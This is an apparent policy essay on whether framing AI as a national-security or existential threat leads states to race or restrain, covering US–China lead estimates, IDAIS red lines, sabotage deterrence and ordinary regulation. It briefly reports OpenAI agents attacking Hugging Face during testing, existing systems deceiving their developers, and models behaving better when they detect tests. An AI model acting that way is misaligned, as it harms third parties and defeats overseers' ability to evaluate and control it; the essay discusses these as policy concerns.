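| 2026 | The Cipher Brief | 2–3 months | None given |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | At least several months | Unspecified estimates of model capability |
| September 2026 | Trump, in CBS News | At least a year, maybe a year and a half | None given |
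| Late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | About 6.5 months | Test scores |
| Late 2026 | ChinaTalk | About 7 months, or 9 with unreleased models | Epoch's release-date comparison, plus its own adjustment |
| November 2026 | Amodei, in Freedom Bunker | Rarely more than 6–12 months | His own judgement |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The Astral Codex Ten figure is roughly the lead that America's computing power ought to produce, though copying can reduce that lead.

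The speakers also have reasons to prefer certain numbers. Trump used his high figure to explain why he would not share technology with China. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, cited a lead of only six to nine months to argue that "every month counts". Americans have used both a long lead and a short one as reasons to keep racing.

### Would the lead survive a slowdown?

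A seven-month lead is small by Aschenbrenner's standard. A six-month delay would use up nearly all of it if China kept its current pace, and the year or two Amodei would like is longer than most estimates of the lead.

ChinaTalk disputes the assumption that China would keep going at the same speed if American companies slowed down. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who keeps up with less effort by riding close behind the leader, out of the wind. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about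 six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

The argument works best for delays in release, which do not slow the development of more capable systems inside the company. That is a serious limitation, since OpenAI's swarm attacked its targets from inside the company's tests. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to do AI research, would address this danger more directly. ChinaTalk expects that such limits would give up a sizable part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

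A country may need almost no lead to adopt milder rules. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI safety measures affect the race so little that it is uncertain whether they help or hurt a country's position. If so, fear of falling behind China is a poor reason to reject them.

China might also respond to an American slowdown by trying harder. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to exploit the pause. In the model, this stops when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut. Anthropic would reply that China can't get far without chips. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and it thinks the United States could secure a 12-to-24-month lead by stopping smuggling, distillation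 and the use of American chips in foreign data centres. Yet NDTV points out that China has kept narrowing the gap despite the restrictions.

A very large lead could provoke China as well. Aschenbrenner expects each side to be tempted to attack its rival's data centres before the rival gains a lasting advantage from superintelligence. His offer to China is partly meant to prevent such an attack. But China would have to believe that a country about to dominate the world would keep its promise not to interfere. Aschenbrenner thinks neither government could trust the other's promise to stop building, and it is not clear why China should trust this one more. Its Foreign Ministry has dismissed Amodei's wish for a large lead as one of the "narratives of threat".

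### Have leaders spent their leads on safety?

A lead gives a country time for caution, but the country may not use it for that. The American government has so far shown little sign of doing so. When Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, he also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would keep its advantage. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, since the United States used its strength to build a regime against their spread. But that regime mainly limited other countries' weapons, so it is weak evidence that a leader will slow its own work.

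Better evidence comes from a company. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and an account of what Anthropic had done voluntarily. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also barred each new model from capabilities research for its first 14 days and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and security. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay.

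These are costly steps for a company in a close commercial race, though most of what outsiders know about them comes from Anthropic. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether a company that is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public should set the pace for everyone. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger TheZvi replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

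While Anthropic waited, Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's restraint, even if sincere, may have reduced its lead over other American companies without reducing the United States' lead over China. This helps explain why Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

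Anthropic also didn't wait for the long lead it had wanted. In May it estimated the American lead at several months and hoped for 12 to 24. By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown, citing the speed of AI development and the OpenAI swarm. Trump, who claimed a much longer lead that month, saw no reason to slow down. Two cases can't settle the matter, but in both, fear of the technology seems to have mattered more than the size of the lead.

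## The case that security language can lead to restraint

If fear of AI can persuade people to slow down, advocates of restraint have a reason to want more security language, as long as it focuses on the right danger. Some ask states to protect humankind and would support measures as large as a worldwide halt. Others ask each state to protect itself, either from a system that nobody controls or from one that helps terrorists make a pathogen or attack a power grid.

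### Speaking for humankind

Three years before he finished his study of failure, Sears proposed a policy in *Existential Security* that took humankind as the referent object, the thing to be protected. He said the main dangers to humankind were those that people create and that could destroy civilisation. States would protect humankind through mutual restraint and resilience, and would plan for generations ahead. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, explain that he meant this as an alternative to national security and to "human security", an older idea that puts individual people first. He kept the word "security" because he thought it would make politicians treat these dangers as important and urgent.

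Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have made a similar appeal about AI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started these meetings in October 2023. Bengio works in Montreal, Russell in California, and Yao and Zhang in Beijing, so neither Washington nor Beijing can easily dismiss their statements as the other's propaganda.

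The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines that participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed on in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. None should seek undue power, give substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or be able to consistently mislead its designers about how close it is to crossing these lines. The scientists recalled that researchers and governments had worked together during the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe.

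Their plan for enforcing the red lines is more radical than the list itself. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, and a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, using rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for the most advanced systems, so a strict regulator would have to stop companies from building them.

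Six months later in Venice, the group called for an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also asked states to cooperate on safety even while competing over capabilities, and to fund research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group turned to keeping advanced AI under human control. It based its argument on evidence that existing systems deceive their developers, according to Gu's Chinese news report *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025).

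Other people want a ban now. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, wrote in 2023 that countries breaking limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is less certain. He told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though nobody knew how to calculate it.

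People who want a halt need to argue that survival is at stake because they are asking for so much. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a government can make AI companies report their training methods and test results without declaring an emergency, since it already asks as much of drug makers and airlines. But they think registering, monitoring and controlling every system above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. A halt would go further. Companies would have to give up enormous revenues, patients might wait longer for new medicines, and armed forces would have to trust a rival. In ordinary politics, all of these groups would bargain for exceptions, and enough exceptions would defeat the halt. A threat to survival is one of the few reasons people accept for refusing to bargain.

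In principle, governments could justify a halt without security language. A one-in-ten chance that eight billion people will die amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and almost any cost-benefit analysis would justify doing a great deal to prevent that. But governments rarely act on expected values based on disputed estimates. Describing AI as a threat to survival may persuade them when the calculation doesn't, although it also means asking people to accept extreme measures before they agree about the odds.

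### Who can speak for everyone?

Sears assumed that the logic of security works the same way whether a state or a species is in danger. Hobson and Corry doubt this. They think that using an idea built around rival states may also bring in the habits of national security. The strongest states, or a small group of security experts, would probably decide what humanity's survival requires and how much force is acceptable, and they could present their own interests as everyone's. Hobson and Corry warn that this way of thinking can lead to global surveillance and pre-emptive policing, measures they find in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on dangerous inventions.

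The air strikes Yudkowsky proposes raise the same problem. He wants them to enforce limits that protect everyone, but a particular country, such as the United States or China, would have to carry them out. The government it bombed would see an attack by a foreign power and could retaliate, even though it might be wrong about the attacker's motives.

The scientists at IDAIS avoid part of this difficulty because they come from rival countries and command no forces. For the same reason, they can't grant anyone a mandate. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that they met senior Chinese officials after agreeing on the red lines in Beijing. The officials expressed enthusiasm, but they can welcome a proposal without giving anything up. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in at least came close to crossing the red line on cyberattacks,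 and no international body was responsible for responding.

In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked governments to create an international body to enforce AI safety standards. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they want it to set standards for isolating models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. This is much less than a halt and resembles how governments already oversee other hazardous industries. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures.

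Writing about nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that protecting humankind will succeed only if states present it as being in their own national interest. A nuclear winter would destroy states along with everyone else, so even a government that cared only about its own country would have a reason to prevent it. Lewis-Jones contrasts security "against" an adversary with security "with" one, an idea that dates to an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme in 1982. But nuclear states have mostly not reasoned this way, so a shared danger is not enough on its own.

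### The machine as a danger to the state

Appealing to national interest avoids the problem of who speaks for humanity. An official already has the authority to say that AI threatens the country, and the audience can pass laws. The important question is whether the resulting measures help or harm other countries.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain this with a distinction from Buzan and Wæver. National and global security have a *positive linkage* when a state acts against a shared danger, so that its measures also protect other states. They have a *negative linkage* when states name each other as the threat, so that each one's protection endangers the other.

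Safeguards against biological weapons are their example of positive linkage. Suppose a government fears that a terrorist could use an AI model to design a pathogen. It requires the country's developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and tightens checks on orders for dangerous DNA sequences. The government may be thinking only of its own citizens. But an epidemic can cross borders, and foreigners who use the same models will face the same limits, so other countries become safer without signing an agreement.

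Some companies already take similar precautions. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), several released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This suggests that such safeguards are practical and that companies can accept the burden, at least while their competitors do the same.

However, a national rule doesn't stop a company in another country from publishing an equally capable model without safeguards, which a terrorist could download instead. The rule benefits other countries only as long as the careful countries make all the most dangerous models. This also gives a government that has adopted safeguards a selfish reason to want other countries to adopt them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that states could sensibly deal with what they can at home first, then negotiate about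 the rest. They note that states gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security before negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention.

Governments that dislike each other may still share an interest in remaining the only body in their own territory that can use large-scale force. AI could threaten that by giving small groups the power of an army or by escaping control. The scientists at IDAIS have moved towards this argument. At their London meeting in 2026, they asked states to recognise a common threat from the spread of AI tools for cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that, within a year, people with little technical skill would be able to mount some attacks that only states can mount now. They described the danger to infrastructure and national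 security, and mentioned loss of control as one of the broader challenges.

Sears and Futerman fear negative linkage. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, like Aschenbrenner, think it could even end in an attack on a rival's data centres.

Some measures don't fit neatly into either pattern. The United States could order its AI companies to protect their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that China can't copy them. The motive would be rivalry, but the order would also keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that how a government describes the threat and which measures it picks matter more than whether it wants to protect the nation or humankind. That seems right, and it means national securitization could produce restraint more often than Sears suggests. But the example also shows how easily a measure against a rival country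 can be mistaken for one against the dangers of AI itself. The same order would give a racing government the secrecy it wanted without making the model any safer.

### Restraint through threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, proposes that rivalry itself could restrain states. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state has a reason to stop a rival from trying to build superintelligence first. If the rival succeeded, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.

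A state that feels threatened by a rival's AI project also has the means to sabotage it, because training an advanced model takes large data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage. It could first spy on the project, then secretly spoil its training runs. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that expects sabotage should see little point in bidding for dominance, so the threat would restrain it even without a treaty.

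If this works, it is a serious counterexample to the claim that naming a rival as the threat leads to a race. Both governments would hold back while thinking about national survival in the most traditional way.

Critics object that such threats could cause the war they aim to prevent. A government can usually recognise a nuclear attack, but it may struggle to tell a bid for superintelligence from work on an ordinary new model. If it waits for certainty, it may be too late to act, so it has an incentive to strike early on poor evidence. Its rival may see the sabotage as the start of a larger attack and strike back. Fear of sabotage could also lead a state to hide or bury its data centres, which would make its intentions harder to read.

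Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that the danger they describe already exists. They argue that states would have reasons to sabotage a rival's project even if nobody had written about doing so, and would be more likely to blunder into war if they had never discussed the rules. The paper therefore recommends that governments build data centres far from cities, make clear in advance how they would escalate, and use inspections to reassure each other.

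This is a fair reply to the charge of inventing the problem, but it is less convincing against the charge that the arrangement is unstable, since clear rules don't help much when neither side can see whether the other has broken them. Inspections would help, but they are a form of verification, and states that could agree on them might be able to agree on limits too. The plan also leaves most development untouched. It would deter a sudden bid for dominance, but the same paper encourages the United States to compete in areas such as chip manufacturing.

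### Safety without slowing down

A more modest argument from 2026 is that each superpower has a national interest in the safety of the other's AI, because an accident in one country can damage the other. Either can act on this interest without slowing down or trusting its rival.

In University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du accept that neither government will hold back while it fears the other's progress. Companies face a similar problem when they decide whether to report a failure. Everybody else can learn from the report, but it embarrasses the company and may show attackers where it is weak. Zhang and Du therefore suggest that the two countries cooperate on the narrow goal of containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and global supply chains. Both countries want this, so even an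 American official who dislikes China has reason to want Chinese companies to be good at it.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own systems for its own reasons, whatever the other did. Officials and researchers would meet to share warnings about new threats and methods for testing whether a model can, for example, design a new pathogen or evade human control. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

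Such meetings carry a risk, since learning how to test for a dangerous ability can also teach people how to build it. Sheehan suggests comparing how much a technique would improve safety with how much it would improve capability. If it would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the principle is sensible. Where the technical details are too sensitive to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

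Sheehan also expects the meetings to reduce fear. If American officials know nothing about Chinese safeguards, they will assume there are none, and Chinese officials will assume the same about America. A diplomat who says China takes a risk "very seriously" may be lying, but a few hours of detailed questions will often show whether the other side has thought about the problem. He describes this as confidence in the other side's understanding, not its intentions.

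Sheehan insists that neither side should treat safety as something to trade, with China offering more of it in return for American chips. He thinks a government that adopts safeguards only as a concession will implement them badly, and he wants safeguards that would survive if a deal broke down. Bengio, quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), instead sees the exchange of promises as the point of an agreement. He thinks an international agreement is in countries' "rational interest" because each wants the other to follow rules, as happened with nuclear risks.

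Safety in parallel is the easiest of these proposals to imagine governments adopting, because they would have to give up so little. Of the four outcomes, it would produce unilateral safeguards in each country while both kept competing. That would help with accidents and misuse that better testing can prevent, but much less if the main danger is that AI advances faster than anyone can learn to control it. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough.

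### Which danger do officials name?

The appeal to national interest leads to restraint only if officials see AI itself, rather than a rival country, as the danger. In American documents, which danger is emphasized seems to depend partly on the office that wrote them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared Biden's 2023 executive order with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. About 20 percent of the coded passages in the executive order concerned regulation, and under 2 percent concerned militarization. In the commission's report, which mentioned China 696 times, about 3 percent concerned regulation and 11 percent concerned militarization.

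These are only two documents, and a commission on national security would be expected to discuss China. But other documents in the study show a similar difference between civilian departments and defence bodies. If the pattern holds, advocates of restraint should care about who handles AI as well as what it is called. Two parts of the Department of Homeland Security have already become involved because of concern about AI, one that counters weapons of mass destruction and one that protects computer networks and infrastructure. Their officials work on hazards that could come from anyone, so they may find it easier to take seriously a danger that comes from AI itself.

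In China, some of the scientists who warn about AI hold posts close to the state. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, notes that Andrew Yao signed the IDAIS statements and helps lead China's AI safety institute. President Xi Jinping has also spoken publicly of losing control of AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion published at Stanford, contributors warn against reading too much into the phrase. The day before Xi's speech, the Communist Party's main theory journal published an essay that used a broad idea of human control, which included preserving people's judgement and power as AI spreads. A government could act on that concern by limiting how much people rely on AI and still do little to contain a system that escapes its makers' control.

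## The case for keeping AI in ordinary politics

Some scholars think it is a mistake to treat AI as a security matter, whether officials see the danger in a rival country or in the technology itself. Most of them accept that AI can do serious harm. They want legislatures, regulators and courts to deal with it much as they do cars and medicines, through laws that people can argue about and later change.

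### Why Wæver wanted less security

E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's 1998 statement that desecuritization is "preferable in the abstract". Wæver argues that people face a threat to survival in both security and insecurity, and that the only difference is whether they have a response to it. He thinks they are often better off when they don't have to see an issue as a threat to survival, and adding more defences won't achieve that.

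His main worry is that officials, who decide what counts as a security problem, can use the label to take control of an issue for selfish reasons, and he sees no easy way to stop them. With AI, a government could classify its tests of a new model and then tell critics that the evidence for its policy is secret. Debate also narrows, because anyone who asks about a measure's cost or its effect on privacy seems to be putting small things ahead of survival.

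Security language also favours central control. Wæver cites Richard Moss, who warned that a centralised response suits an invasion but works badly for most environmental problems. Buzan preferred to make producers and consumers count environmental damage as a cost. A similar approach to AI might rely on liability, since a company that must pay for the damage its model does has a reason to test it, even if the government does not see AI as a threat.

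Wæver adds that security is a conservative idea because it means defending what already exists, whether or not it deserves defending. A government that regards its largest AI companies as national assets could end up protecting them from competitors and lawsuits.

Buzan also saw that people still use the security label because it signals danger, sets priorities and gets urgent action. This is a difficulty for Wæver's view, since people who want to keep an issue out of emergency politics need another way to make busy governments act on it.

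### Who decides what humanity needs?

An advocate of humanity securitization could reply that these are faults of *national* security, and that protecting everyone would avoid them. Hobson and Corry doubt this in their reply to Sears, though they credit him with stating openly what other researchers on existential risk had only assumed. They fear that strong states would pass off their own interests as everyone's, and they also object to the idea of "humanity" itself.

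Some people are much more exposed to a danger than others, and some do much more to cause it, but the word "humanity" suggests a single group with a single interest. Hobson and Corry also point out that people have used the words "humanity" and "civilisation" to exclude those they called savages, and that liberal states have justified wars as the protection of human life.

People who want to keep AI in ordinary politics worry about governments applying emergency measures to risks, meaning conditions that make harm possible. Such conditions are everywhere, and if governments treat them all as threats to survival, the emergency may never end. For example, someone could misuse almost any capable AI model, so a government that wanted to remove that possibility would have to watch everyone who had one.

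These are warnings about what could happen, and Hobson and Corry leave open whether existential security would bring necessary collective action instead. Human extinction would kill the powerful too, which gives people a common interest they lack in most wars. The burden of preventing it could still fall unfairly. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit computing power and imposed the limit worldwide, most countries would have had no say.

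*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) makes a similar objection to the experts who define the danger. Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk covers threats to humanity's potential as well as its survival. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would probably find this absurd. A government that took emergency powers to protect humanity in Bostrom's sense would be protecting a future that a small group prefers. Cremer and Kemp want wider public deliberation, partly to reduce what they call "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good.

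This objection is weaker against people who only warn that AI might kill everyone. Democratic control could also lead to strict rules, since voters might want tighter limits than the experts do.

### Learning from aircraft and medicines

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend managing AI as a risk through conventional policymaking. They expect this approach to last longer than a policy built around a threat and to make cooperation between countries easier. Existing rules for medicines and aircraft give some idea of how it could work.

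A drug company has to show regulators evidence from clinical trials before it can sell a new medicine. It must also report side effects afterwards, because trials often miss rare ones. An AI law could likewise require independent testing before a model is released, for instance to see whether it helps people make a pathogen. It could also require companies to report problems that users find later.

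Aviation is a better guide to incident disclosure. Airlines report near misses as well as crashes, and investigators publish what they find so that other airlines can fix the same fault. In many countries the investigators work separately from the authorities that assign blame, which makes people more willing to talk. AI companies have the same reasons to keep quiet about failures, so they might need similar protection.

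Ordinary regulators can also act quickly when they already have the power to do so. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, without having to declare a threat to national survival. But the first crash had happened more than four months earlier, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Waiting for clear evidence may be acceptable when the worst case is a plane crash, but much less so when it is an epidemic.

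The comparison with drug regulation has other limits. Some AI models recognise when they are being tested and behave better, which a drug can't do. And rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. Drug regulation partly addresses this problem, since companies generally need permission before they try a new drug on people.

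### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, gave this camp its best-known slogan in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They group AI with electricity, the car and the internet, as Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. In slides based on the work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. Companies have to build products around a new ability and reorganise their work before it changes much.

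A "normal" technology can still do harm. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that powerful technologies often have social effects that nobody predicts, and that the harm some chatbots do by flattering their users surprised most observers. But they oppose laws aimed at the catastrophic dangers of future AI. According to the legal review site Jotwell, they think such laws would be premature and would address the wrong problems.

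Slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026 as a reply to Derek Thompson, a journalist who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary limits on what companies can release. They propose *resilience* instead, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would pay people to find software faults, help hospitals and power grids defend themselves, and screen orders for synthetic DNA, all of which work whether or not an attacker has used AI.

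Those who want to keep AI in ordinary politics think that restricting access to it would work badly because AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. Rivals can match the best models within months, and companies publish *open-weight* models that anyone can download. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would need ever more control, first over open-weight models, then over every release, and perhaps over where researchers may travel. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

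The encryption case shows how governments can misjudge a technology. The claim about bottlenecks is weaker, since training the most advanced models still takes huge numbers of chips. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that defenders have coped for years with "superhuman" tools for finding software faults. But those tools mostly find faults, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview can also combine faults into attacks.

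The day after that essay appeared, Kapoor and Narayanan published a post with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, examining Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. They found the claim misleading because the prompt ran to thousands of lines. But they acknowledged growing evidence that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help, and called for independent researchers to test this.

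Both pieces appeared about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack is harder to fit into their argument. One of their objections to restrictions on AI companies is that they burden toolmakers instead of the criminals who misuse the tools. No criminal was misusing OpenAI's agents in this attack. Better defences at Hugging Face might have helped, but so might limits on OpenAI.

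*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be right, but it is not evidence that the essay is false.

### Security arguments in Brussels

Regulators may not be able to keep security out of their work. Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, studied the European Union's AI Act while it was still a draft. The European Commission, which has few powers over defence, had deliberately left out military AI, but security arguments entered anyway. The draft banned most public uses of facial recognition but made exceptions for law enforcement. Many Americans also argued that Europe was deluded to want its own approach to AI and should join an alliance to contain China.

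Mügge thinks officials are vulnerable to security arguments about AI because they can't easily judge what it can do. They depend on experts from companies and find plausible claims about security hard to refute. The same software often has both civilian and military uses, so officials who treat every doubtful case as a security matter will soon have a great many of them. Countries then tend to cooperate along alliance lines, which makes it harder to agree on rules with a rival.

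Regulated companies can benefit too. *Is Europe's Tech Regulation a Gift to Russia*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, argued that European rules for large technology platforms neglected security and that few could match the protection Google, Apple and Facebook provide.

The Commission has also used security arguments. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) describes how the Commission presented its interventions in computer chips and raw materials as protection for the single market, which won over businesses that might have opposed them. But the laws did less than this language suggested, because money was short and member states disagreed. Chander and Gürses (2024), in *From Infrastructural Power to Redistribution*, see a wider shift, with European digital projects increasingly serving the military and the police.

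None of this amounts to emergency rule. Mügge uses "securitization" loosely to mean giving security priority over aims such as privacy or trade, and he thought the outcome for AI was still undecided. He notes that fear of an arms race can make governments more interested in international agreements. Security arguments changed parts of the final AI Act, which became law in 2024 and kept exceptions for the police, but most of the Act sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is.

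### Is ordinary politics fast enough?

The AI Act also shows how slow ordinary politics can be. It became law more than three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in between. Amodei, by contrast, thinks it could take 6 to 12 months for a swarm of AI agents to become able to take over the internet. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with him, argues that AI can't be a normal technology for policymakers if it advances as far as he expects. Clark fears that people who dismiss its implications will be left reacting to events.

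Kapoor and Narayanan admit much of this. They blame decades of accumulating procedures and vetoes for the American government's inability to do routine things well. Even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides support, they had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026. This is a problem for their own proposal because resilience requires many slow institutions to work together, and if dangerous abilities spread within months, hospitals and power grids have only months to prepare.

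Proponents of keeping AI in ordinary politics argue that restrictions would gain only a few months, and that an unprepared society would suffer more when they failed. This is a good reason to invest in resilience whatever else a government does, but a weaker reason to reject restrictions, because a few months could be very valuable to a hospital that is still repairing its software.

Speed aside, a halt is hard to justify in ordinary politics, because legislators would weigh it against AI's many benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan would see this as an advantage of ordinary politics, but people who expect AI to kill everyone would not.

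### Which measures need emergency powers?

The disagreement is smaller over particular measures. Clark describes several strategies open to the United States. One relies on voluntary commitments, gradual release, independent evaluation and incident reporting, and another on a verifiable global halt.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The last is the better test of whether a measure needs emergency powers, since the first two are poor signs on their own. Laws on medicines, for example, restrict every company before its drug has hurt anyone, but legislatures passed them in the usual way.

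| Measure | Does it need emergency powers? | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports | No | Companies fear embarrassment and lawsuits |
| Independent tests before release | No | Tests can miss dangerous behaviour |
| Stronger defences and DNA screening | No | Many agencies must act, and someone must pay |
| Export controls on chips | No, though they rest on a security argument | They do not limit the state's own developers |
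| Withdrawal of one dangerous model | No, if a law already allows it | Officials must decide quickly on incomplete evidence |
| Licences for powerful models | No, but they give the state lasting control | Officials could use them to suppress research or competition |
| Executive orders that override normal lawmaking | Yes | Courts and legislators may have little chance to object |
| A worldwide halt | Probably | Rival states must accept it and give up large benefits |
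| Inspections in a rival's data centres | No, if both states ratify a treaty | The rival must let inspectors in |

Most of the useful measures need only ordinary laws, which supports Wæver's preference for ordinary politics. But legislators may not pass even these measures unless people are alarmed. Incident reporting, for example, is legally simple, yet Congress could ignore it for years if nobody were frightened. Some fear can therefore help advocates of ordinary politics, even though they distrust it, provided that legislators respond with laws that courts can review and later legislatures can repeal.

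Licensing is the hardest measure to classify as either ordinary regulation or a security measure. A narrow law might cover only a few very powerful models and let companies appeal, much as medicine laws do. A broad law could let officials decide what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably ask people who want such controls to specify their limits in advance.

International inspections can become routine, as they have for civilian nuclear plants. But Kapoor and Narayanan note that enforcing limits on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. People who expect AI to become uncontrollable within a year or two will think that is too slow.

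## How fear of the technology and fear of the rival change the choice to race

Most governments that take advanced AI seriously probably fear both the technology and a rival state. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, helps work out what happens when a government has both fears. It shows what a leader with given beliefs has reason to do, but it doesn't settle how dangerous AI is.

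### The security dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the security dilemma, each state's precautions alarm the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote a classic analysis of it in 1978. Abraham, Kavner and Moon note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that the dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes the two hard to tell apart, since a data centre that trains a model for hospitals could also train one for cyberattacks.

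The security dilemma explains how fear spreads from one state to another. Whether a frightened state could stop racing depends on what it expects to gain and lose.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet. If the AI race is like this, a government will race even when it is certain that its rival won't.

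In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Both would prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases rabbits goes hungry, so each needs to trust the other. A government in this position would prefer to hold back if it expected its rival to do the same. Inspections could then be enough to prevent a race by giving each side a reason to trust the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone doesn't prevent a race, so someone has to change the rewards or punish the state that races.

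### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Two states each decide once, at the same time, whether to race towards very powerful AI or restrain themselves. V is what a state gains by leading alone, and L is what it loses if its rival leads. C is what each state loses in a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is p if one state races and q if both do. If both race, each has an even chance of leading.

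| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **State restrains** | 0 | −L − pC |
| **State races** | V − pC | (V − L)/2 − qC |

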